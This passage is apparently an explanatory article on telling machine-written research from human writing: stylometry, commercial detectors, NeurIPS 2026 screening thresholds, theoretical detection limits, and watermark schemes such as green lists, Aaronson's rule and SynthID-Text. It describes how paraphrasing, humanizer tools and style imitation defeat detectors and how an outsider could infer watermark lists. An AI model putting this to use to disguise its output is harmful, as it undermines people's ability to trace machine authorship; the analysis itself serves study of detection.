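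A model may also be able to imitate someone's style without being given samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they post in, and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the comments. It had rated 166 of the users as familiar and also recognised their real comments. For 74 of these users, it attributed at least one imitation to the real person. It made no such mistake for the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so another method might have caught them. Still, researchers who have posted on LessWrong for years are probably more like the 166 familiar users than the 149 unfamiliar ones.

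### Applying this to a research paper

Stylometry is difficult on research papers, partly because their sections are short. In a 250-word abstract, on the same simplified assumptions as before, Hamilton would leave out "upon" 47% of the time and Madison 96%, so its absence favours Madison by only 2 to 1, instead of 290 to 1. Other words help, but each is also weaker evidence in a short text. Even Fable 5.2 correctly attributed only 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000.

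Co-authorship can also lead to a paper being attributed to someone who wrote none of it. Suppose authors A and B from the Delta example each write half of a paper. The paper then averages 58 uses of "the" per 1,000 words, 4.25 of "but" and 3 of "which", giving A and B a Delta of 1.0 each. Author C, whose rates match the corpus means exactly, gets a Delta of 0.17, so the paper would be attributed to C.

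Testing each section of a co-authored paper separately avoids averaging the authors' styles but leaves less text to test. It also requires a sample that each author wrote alone, and some researchers have never published a paper alone. Their forum posts might do instead, but posts and papers differ in style for reasons unrelated to the author. *Stylometry and forensic science* (Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, warns that studies often use long texts of similar genre and topic, and so overestimate how well the methods work on real cases. Accuracy also falls as the number of candidates rises.

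Cammarota and colleagues also point out that editors can add or remove the words that an analyst counts. This affects even the founding case, since *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* cites an editor's remark that nearly a thousand small changes had made the essays clearer. House style could also remove some of the signs that point to a particular model. The models in Desai and colleagues' study associated GPT with curly quotation marks and a missing comma before "and", and Claude with spaces around dashes, all of which a copy-editor could change in minutes.

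A model that edits or drafts a text can hide the human author almost completely. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 signed journal reviews, and Pangram flagged 770 of them as machine-written. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of the unflagged reviews, but no model did so for more than 4% of the flagged ones.

People who read a lot of model output may also start to write like it. An analyst who suspects this of a researcher has no good sample to compare with, because the researcher's 2020 posts predate any such habits and a model may have written parts of this year's posts. Rudman's complaint about the 20-year gap in Madison's samples also applies here, though the gap is much shorter.

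Suppose someone doubts that a researcher wrote the long discussion section of an alignment paper that lists her as one of three authors. An analyst could compare the section with her solo posts and with other alignment researchers' writing. A poor match with her posts would mean little, because a co-author, a copy-editor, a model or a change in her own habits could explain it. A close match would be stronger evidence that she wrote the section, because casual imitations usually fail, but it would not show that the ideas were hers.

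The analyst would do best with a narrower question, such as which of two co-authors drafted a long, lightly edited section, provided both have published alone. This is close to the problem Mosteller and Wallace faced. A model can be a third candidate, and in one respect it is easier to test than the humans, because anyone with access to it can have it write the same section many times to produce plenty of text for comparison.

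## How reliably can detectors tell machine-written research from human writing?

The best commercial detectors almost never flag academic prose that a person wrote without AI, and they catch nearly all the text that a model writes from a plain prompt. They are much less reliable when a person and a model both shaped the text, or when someone has reworded machine text to avoid detection.

### Measuring predictability

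Older detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A model writes by choosing tokens that it rates as probable, so its output tends to be predictable to other models too. The usual measure is perplexity, and a low value suggests machine writing. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

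Low perplexity doesn't prove that a machine wrote a text, because people also use predictable phrases such as "To the best of our knowledge". DetectGPT, from 2023, compares the probability a model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes. A model's own output usually sits near a peak in the probabilities it assigns, so almost any change makes the text less probable. Changes to human text lower its probability less consistently. For example, if a model gives a passage a log-probability of −200 and the altered versions an average of −215, the drop of 15 suggests that a machine wrote the passage, while a drop from −260 to −261 would suggest that a human did. DetectGPT works best with access to the model that wrote the text, but reviewers seldom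 know which model that was.

Binoculars, from 2024, uses two models to correct for unusual topics. A chatbot asked to compare neural networks to sourdough will write some improbable sentences, which a detector without access to the prompt may classify as human writing. Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for machine text.

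Detectors can give very different results on the same documents. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them, Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker successor to DetectGPT) flagged 25.2%, and four detectors that use simpler statistics, such as average token probability, flagged at least 99.8%. Part of the difference comes from the cut-off. The study rescaled every detector's output to between 0 and 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them, so the detectors that flagged nearly everything might have done better with a higher one. The study included no machine-written texts, so it can't show how many Binoculars would catch at that cut-off.

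### Training a classifier

Pangram belongs to a second family of detectors, trained classifiers. Its developers train a neural network to tell apart pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, on the same subject and of similar length. A classifier trained only on human physics papers and machine-written cookery blogs might learn to recognise physics instead of human writing. The developers then look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and add them to the training data. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies instead on perplexity and on burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

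Training doesn't guarantee a good detector. In Park and colleagues' study, an open classifier based on RoBERTa flagged 93.1% of the human-written documents as machine-written. A classifier may also miss text from a model released after its training. In one test, models rewrote sections of ten human-written papers. Pangram fully flagged only 7 of the 10 abstracts by ChatGPT 5.1, which OpenAI had just released, but it fully flagged every section by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also very recent.

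A detector also cannot give reasons that a reader can check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector returns only a label and a score, while a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage.

### The NeurIPS position papers

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track published the tests behind their use of the detector Pangram. Their rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and "similar peripheral changes". Pangram flagged every window of text in 28.2% of submissions (273 of 969), giving them a score of 100%. The chairs compared this rate with those for earlier submissions, another NeurIPS track and FAccT, a conference whose papers resemble position papers.

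| Papers | Scored at least 50% | Scored at least 90% | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Evaluations and Datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The chairs worried that Pangram, with its default windows of 250 to 350 words, might flag a whole window when AI wrote only a few sentences of it. They tried smaller windows on the submissions and on ten "position papers" they had ChatGPT write. With windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But only seven of the ten ChatGPT papers still scored that high, and with 50-word windows none did. The chairs settled on 100 words, accepting that they would miss some machine-written papers.

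If all the submissions that first scored 90% had been entirely machine-written, about seven in ten of them, or 30% of all submissions, should have stayed above that score. Only 12.7% of all submissions did, which suggests that many of the high scorers mixed human and machine prose, although ten ChatGPT papers are too few to establish this.

The chairs also tested 12 uses of AI, using GPT-5.5 to apply each one to a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers. They classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible, and heavy copy-editing, restructuring, translation, and alternating human and AI revision as borderline. Four uses clearly broke the rule: writing from a one-sentence plan, changing the argument, writing an original passage, and writing an original passage that a human then lightly edited. For the last two tests, they inserted obvious chatbot phrases into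 human text and had the model complete passages after seeing only part of them.

Pangram flagged the uses that clearly broke the rule but none of the permissible edits, though it is unclear from the chairs' wording whether they count borderline edits as permissible here. It never flagged a passage that was 20% or less AI-written.

The chairs then set these thresholds:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
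|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for draft histories | 123 |

The 178 rejections, 18.4% of submissions, carried no normal right of appeal.

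Two of the further conditions are weaker evidence than they seem. If Pangram wrongly flags a paper because of its author's style, it may well flag the author's next paper too, so the first rejection isn't independent support for the second. Authors who deny using AI include both liars and honest people whom Pangram has wrongly flagged. The third row could therefore catch the authors whom a venue should most want to protect, although the 2022 control suggests that few human-written papers would reach 50%.

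### What ten passages can show

Zero flags in ten passages doesn't rule out a substantial flag rate. If Pangram flagged 20% of all proofread passages, it would still flag none in a sample of ten about 11% of the time. At a true rate of 26%, it would flag none about 5% of the time. Proofreading and light copy-editing together make 20 tests, but both used the same ten passages, so the second set adds less information than ten new passages would. The test shows that Pangram doesn't flag most passages after light editing by GPT-5.5, but not that such flags are rare.

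The chairs were judging whole papers, however, which makes the uncertainty less alarming but doesn't remove it, because errors in different windows aren't independent. An 8,000-word paper contains about 80 windows of 100 words. If Pangram had an independent 20% chance of flagging each window, it would flag about 16, and it would almost never flag the 72 needed for a score of 90%. But one person usually writes or edits many windows of a paper, often with the same chatbot and instructions, so whatever triggers a false flag in one window may trigger it in most of the others. A better test would have taken several hundred complete human papers, had different models copy-edit them, and counted how many crossed the actual thresholds.

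The 2022 control uses whole papers, but they were written before ChatGPT was available to copy-edit them, so it only shows how Pangram treats unassisted writing. A NeurIPS author could ask a chatbot to fix the grammar throughout a paper without breaking the rule, but the control includes no papers edited this way.

### Human and machine prose

Other tests support the chairs' finding on unassisted writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and on versions rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It also had three models write new pieces in the style of particular authors, then write on the same topics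 from a plain prompt.

| Text | Source | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts, 2013–2015 | Karr and colleagues | 0 of 306 | 0 of 306 |
| Human scientific passages, before 2022 | Epoch AI | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 |
| Human biomedical papers, 2021 | She | 0 of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Abstracts a model wrote from the rest of the paper | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 85% |
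| Scientific passages from a plain prompt | Epoch AI | 99 of 99 | 98 of 99 |
| Scientific passages imitating an author | Epoch AI | 74 of 99 | 75 of 99 |
| Human abstracts a model had polished | Karr and colleagues | 64–80% | 38–49% |

Pangram falsely flagged none of the 1,630 pieces of human academic writing, including the 159 FAccT papers. If these were independent tests of the same thing, the false positive rate would very probably be below 0.2%, but they range from abstracts to whole papers, and some passages share an author. Pangram may also have trained on some of these old texts. Still, a detector that often mistook academic prose for machine output would be unlikely to produce this result.

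The third detector in Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai, flagged 19 of the 495 human passages as machine-written. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction and only one was scientific, so a detector's error rate in one genre can be a poor predictor of its error rate in another.

For the same reason, an earlier audit with very favourable results is limited evidence about research papers, despite its size. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages and matching texts by four models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the machine-written ones, but the genres were news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. In a smaller test that included machine-written research abstracts, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts.

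Recent human writing is harder to test, because nobody can be sure that it is human. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 in Karr and colleagues' sample, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some of these researchers surely used AI and others may have picked up its style, but the data can't separate the two groups. All the reassuring results for human academic prose come from people who wrote before they could have read much model output.

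A second detector isn't always much of a check on the first. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of 1,000 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. Each of those 108 could be a false positive by Pangram or a miss by GPTZero. A miss seems more likely because Pangram rarely flags old human text, but an accused author would have reason to argue that Pangram was wrong.

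### Edited and translated text

In the NeurIPS test, Pangram flagged none of the lightly edited passages, but it flagged 64% of the 2013–2015 abstracts and 80% of the newer ones that Karr and colleagues had polished with Gemini. At least part of this gap is due to the instructions. The NeurIPS chairs asked GPT-5.5 to correct errors or smooth awkward phrases. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it would "sound better and more human-like", which is closer to the chairs' borderline category of heavy copy-editing. Many researchers probably don't distinguish these requests when they ask a chatbot to improve an abstract's English.

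Whether such a flag is an error depends on the venue's rules. Pangram correctly detected that a model had changed the wording, so the flag would be correct under a ban on all AI writing, but it could get an innocent author punished where polishing is allowed. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) therefore argues that a detector should report its evidence and uncertainty about whether someone broke a particular venue's policy, instead of "AI detected".

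AI editing leaves traces because models use some words much more often than people do. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. A few such words could make a human argument look more machine-written without changing the argument.

Some detectors have a "mixed" label for these cases, but counting it as AI produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled admissions essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts were both included.

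Newer methods try to measure how much a model changed a text. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity to get an overall magnitude. Light changes to half a text (0.5 × 0.2) and a complete rewrite of a tenth of it (0.1 × 1.0) both come to 0.1. The word-level scores can tell these cases apart, which matters if the rewritten tenth is the paper's main claim. In tests, the magnitude rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited machine text and hardly moved when people edited human text.

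There is much less evidence on translation. The NeurIPS chairs included it among their borderline uses but had only ten passages, and Karr and colleagues didn't test it. In principle, a detector should flag a paper that a model translated from Korean, even if a person did all the research and wrote the entire original, because the model chose every English word.

### Writers whose first language isn't English

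The best-known evidence of bias comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. Schnell recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

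The likely cause was perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes their prose more predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though a machine had now edited them. Simplifying the American essays raised their false positive rate.

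Later work shows that detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that careful development can avoid the bias. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Most abstracts would fall below that minimum, but few full papers would.

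Park and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The simplest predictability measures flagged nearly every document by a non-native writer, while Binoculars flagged almost none. But the study had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of each error rate is due to language background. It also didn't test any commercial detectors.

The same study shows that style alone can change how often detectors mistake human writing for machine writing. After native speakers at a paid editing company had edited the documents by hand, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of a trained classifier called MAGE fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The company barred its editors from using AI to rewrite anything.

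For Pangram, She cites benchmarks with false positive rates of 0.01% to 0.1% that include essays by non-native speakers. The results She reports are also evidence against a large bias toward flagging non-native writers. If Pangram flagged many recent South Korean papers because it mistook Korean scientists' English for machine prose, we would expect it to have flagged some papers from 2021 too, but it flagged none. AI translation and editing is a better explanation, though non-native writers would still be at greater risk wherever a venue treats such help as misconduct.

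### Disguised machine text

Rewording machine text can defeat most detectors. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues tested repeated automatic paraphrasing in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). At a false positive rate of 1%, a RoBERTa classifier's true positive rate fell from 100% to 60%. DetectGPT and similar methods nearly always scored machine text above human text before paraphrasing, but only about a quarter of the time afterward, which is worse than guessing. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

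Evidence on current detectors conflicts. Jabarian and Imas found in August 2025 that Pangram still caught nearly all machine text that had been run through a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to look human. GPTZero and Originality.ai were more vulnerable. A year later Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, and both Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96% of the machine-rewritten abstracts. So Pangram's success against one humanizer doesn't carry over to another, and its makers may since have trained it on the output of either.

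Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still described the research correctly. That matters for a safety paper, where replacing "reward" with "incentive" might change a technical claim. An author would have to check every altered sentence, and someone who had a model write the paper to save time may not bother.

Imitation is also fairly effective at evading detectors. Pangram missed 25 of Epoch AI's 99 scientific imitations, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only one of 99 fiction imitations. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, which makes the detectors look somewhat worse. Even so, a reviewer can't infer much from a clean score if the author had reason to hide a model's involvement. Detectors most easily catch authors who didn't try to hide it, including some who thought they were following the rules.

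### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text from the same set. It is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

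Suppose every text were a single word, either "but" or "however", and humans chose "but" 60% of the time and models 40%. The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text would be 0.2. The best detector would flag every "however", catching 60% of machine texts and wrongly flagging 40% of human ones. In general, TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts a detector flags form one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

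The theorem turns this into a limit on the area under the detection curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the curve can be at most TV above the diagonal, it must leave out a triangle in the corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area gives:

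area ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2 = 1/2 + TV − TV² / 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve is at most 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% at that false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would become harder because better models would write more like people. Their evidence came from simulated data and from GPT-2, whose larger versions produced text closer to human writing. Their theorem limits a detector's performance by the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, so a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate also gives a minimum for TV. Pangram caught all 99 of Epoch AI's plainly prompted scientific passages and flagged none of the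 165 human ones. Unless that was a fluke, TV for those texts was close to 1 in mid-2026. The two kinds of text may still differ this much because companies train chatbots to be helpful and polished, which doesn't necessarily make them write like a typical scientist.

The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.75 for the imitations. This supports a different part of Sadasivan and colleagues' argument, that someone can deliberately make machine text more like human text. The minimum applies only to these authors and models, though. As Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human writing, and a detector that separates one pair of sources well may fail on an untested pair.

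### More text helps

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough text. In the example above, a detector given one word is wrong 40% of the time. If it is given 25 independent choices by the same writer and follows the majority, it is wrong about 15% of the time, and with 101 choices about 2%. TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows, even though TV for a single word is still 0.2.

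They also worked out how much text a detector needs. For a single-sample TV of δ and a target area of ε, the number of samples must be at least proportional to:

(1 / δ²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

Halving the difference between human and machine writing quadruples the amount of text a detector needs to tell them apart. As long as some difference remains, detection is possible with enough text.

The two results are consistent, because Sadasivan and colleagues' limit also applies to a collection if one uses the collection's larger TV. The disagreement is about whether a reader will have enough text. The amount of text mattered in the NeurIPS window tests, where Pangram gave all ten ChatGPT papers a score of 100% with windows of about 300 words, but none reached 90% with windows of 50 words.

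A research paper's length helps a detector less than the formula from Chakraborty and colleagues suggests. The simplest version of their proof assumes independent samples from one source. Sentences in a paper depend on one another, which a further version of the proof addresses. They also often come from more than one source. If a model wrote the abstract and discussion and two people wrote the rest, a detector gains nothing by pooling the sections and must judge each one on its own few hundred words.

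Several papers by one author would provide more text, but they would be better evidence of whether the author regularly uses a model than of whether a model wrote a particular paper.

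## How does a text watermark work?

A text watermark works by making a model's choices between equally good words depend on a secret key. The text contains no hidden characters and looks normal to a reader. Someone with the key can check whether the words follow it more often than they would by chance.

### Where the key comes in

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Separate software, the sampler, then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" would both fit, so the choice between them usually depends on a random number.

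A watermark makes the choice of the next token depend on a pseudorandom function. The function takes a secret key and the last few tokens and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same numbers. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game plays as usual, but someone who knows the digits could recognise them afterwards from the list of moves.

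A checker with the key can recompute the numbers from the text, without the prompt or the model. Pangram instead looks for patterns that appear in model-written text even without a watermark.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest scheme to analyse. Before the model picks a token, a program combines the key with the previous token, or the previous few, to produce a seed. The seed determines how the program splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the sampler favours green tokens. The split changes with the preceding words, so "grey" might be green after "cold and" but red after "wet and".

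In the strictest version, the model never picks a red token. The chance that 16 tokens written without the key would all be green is 1 in 65,536, so even a short sentence could reveal the mark. But half the time, the model couldn't write "Obama" after "Barack".

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule, which adds a constant to the logit of every green token. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. This has a large effect when several words are likely, but almost none when only one word fits. If "grey" (green) and "overcast" (red) each had a 50% chance, the rule raises the chance of "grey" to 88%. If "Obama" is red and had a 99.9% chance, its chance falls only to 99.3%, even if every alternative is green.

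To test a text of T tokens, the checker counts the green ones. Without the key, each token has a 50% chance of being green, so about T/2 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). The test statistic is the number of standard deviations above that expectation:

z = (green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

In a text of 200 tokens, about 100 should be green by chance. If 130 are, z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2, and unmarked text has a count that high only about 1 time in 90,000. If someone rewrites the text and only 112 tokens are still green, z drops to about 1.7, which unmarked text reaches about 1 time in 22. A journal that treated a z of 1.7 as proof of a watermark would wrongly flag about 45 of every 1,000 unmarked papers.

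The false positive rate of this test can be calculated, whereas a detector's has to be measured on samples of human writing. The test's rate also shouldn't depend on whether the author is a native speaker, because the lists are random. But as with a detector's flag, the probability that a text with a high z is marked depends on the base rate. With a threshold of z = 4, the false positive rate is about 0.003%. If 0.1% of a million documents were marked and the test caught 90% of them, it would flag about 900 marked documents and about 30 unmarked ones, so about 97% of its flags would be right.

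Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the soft rule on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, by having it continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each. At z = 4, they found the mark in 98.4% of the continuations. With a weaker preference for green tokens (adding 1 instead of 2), they found it in only 76.7%. A stronger preference makes the mark easier to find but can make the prose worse.

That test produced no false positives, but about 500 texts are far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar scheme on a million unmarked texts. They set the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000, which should have produced about ten false positives, and they saw six. The same test found the mark in 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens.

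The number of previous tokens that go into the seed is a compromise between keeping the lists secret and letting the watermark survive edits. With one token, an outsider can collect a lot of the model's output, count which words tend to follow which, and gradually work out the lists. With five, there are too many combinations for that, but changing one word also scrambles the lists for the next five tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three for the basic scheme.

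### Aaronson's scheme

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermark he had developed at OpenAI. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, so it avoids the green list's trade-off between prose quality and watermark strength.

Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). The key and the recent tokens assign each candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token probability p, the sampler picks the token with the largest value of:

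r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. The exponents are 1.25 and 5. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", raising each r to its exponent gives 0.42 and 0.33, so the sampler picks "overcast". If r for "grey" were 0.9, its value would be 0.59 and the sampler would pick it instead. An unlikely token therefore needs an r close to 1 to be picked.

The rule picks "grey" exactly 20% of the time if the r values are uniformly random. The probability that r^(1/p) falls below some number x is x^p. With two tokens of probabilities p and q, the first therefore wins with probability:

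∫ p x^(p−1) · x^q dx, from 0 to 1 = p / (p + q) = p

The last step holds because p and q add up to 1. The same argument works for any number of tokens.

The checker can't recover the probabilities without the prompt, but can recompute r for every token in the text. Tokens in marked text tend to have a high r, because a high r made them more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's score adds up log(1/(1 − r)) over the text. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the average is 1.5 where the model was choosing evenly between two tokens and about 2.1 where it was choosing evenly among four.

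If every token in a 200-token watermarked text came from an even choice between two, the expected score would be 300, compared with 200 for unmarked text. The standard deviation for unmarked text is √200, or about 14, so the marked text would typically score about 7 standard deviations above the unmarked average. In real text, many positions allow much less choice, but Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in a prototype at OpenAI.

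### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also changes only the sampler. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. A pseudorandom function of the key and the previous four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The sampler draws the candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token can enter several times. It then pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher score for that round wins each pair, with ties broken at random.

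Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, works through a three-round tournament to continue the sentence about the weather:

| Token | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three rounds need eight contestants. Here the sampler draws "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "cloudy" and "gloomy" once each. In round 1, "cloudy" ties with "grey" and advances by luck, another "grey" beats "overcast", the second "overcast" advances after a tie with "gloomy", and "grey" advances from the last match because both contestants are "grey". In round 2, "grey" advances after a tie with "cloudy", and "overcast" beats the other "grey". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "grey".

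Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running them all would take more than a billion contestants per token, but calculating the winner's probabilities directly gives the same result. In their tests, 30 rounds slowed a small model by only 0.57%.

To test a text, the checker averages its tokens' scores across all rounds. In unmarked text the average should be close to 0.5. If the model was choosing evenly between two tokens, the contestants in a first-round pair differ half the time. The higher score in a pair averages 0.75 when the tokens differ and 0.5 when they are the same, so the winner's average first-round score is 0.625. The second-round average falls to about 0.609 because the first round has already reduced the freedom to choose. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes this decline and explains that SynthID-Text's weighted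 test therefore gives the early rounds more weight.

Small differences from 0.5 can be significant because there are many scores. A text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores over 30 rounds, so the standard deviation of the average is about 0.0065. An average of 0.53 would be more than 4 standard deviations above 0.5, if the text contains no repeated passages.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the detection rates of SynthID-Text and Aaronson's scheme on texts of the same length. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected more of the marked texts, and its advantage was larger when the model's output was more predictable.

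Google also tested whether users would notice the watermark by randomly sending some Gemini chatbot queries to a watermarked version and an equal share to an ordinary one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark didn't make ordinary chatbot answers noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence about technical writing, since a user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer with a subtle error. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in correctness or four other aspects of quality.

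### What "distortion-free" means

A watermark is distortion-free if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Dathathri and colleagues point out that researchers have used the term for several guarantees. The weakest covers only the choice of a single token, while stronger ones cover the probability of a whole response or of several responses together.

SynthID-Text's tournament meets the single-token guarantee if each match has exactly two contestants. Before anyone knows the key, either contestant is equally likely to win, so the match is a random choice between two tokens drawn from the model's probabilities. This no longer works with three contestants. If two of them are "grey" and one is "overcast", both copies of "grey" have the same score. "Overcast" therefore wins outright a quarter of the time and ties half the time, with a one-in-three chance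 of winning each tie. In total it wins 5 times in 12 instead of the correct 4 in 12. Matches with more than two contestants make the mark stronger, but they favour less likely words.

The guarantee is an average over keys, but a company uses one key for many responses. If a sequence of four tokens recurs in a response, the scores favour the same next word again, which can cause the model to repeat itself. Dathathri and colleagues avoid this by not marking a token if the four-token sequence before it has already occurred in that response. This gives the stronger guarantee for a single response, and they tested this setting on Gemini.

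That setting doesn't guarantee normal variety across responses. A safety researcher who asks a model for 50 rewordings of a test prompt could get a narrower range than she would without the watermark, even though each one reads well. *MirrorMark* (2026) notes that Aaronson's scheme always gives the same token for the same prompt and key. SynthID-Text still leaves some choices to chance. It can also keep a record of contexts across several responses, but this makes the mark harder to detect and needs more computation.

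### Length and freedom of choice

How well any of these marks can be detected depends on the length of the text and how much freedom the model had in writing it. With Aaronson's score, if every token is an even choice between two options, the expected z is about 3.5 for 50 tokens, 7 for 200 and 14 for 800. Four times as much text doubles z because the signal grows in proportion to length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of length.

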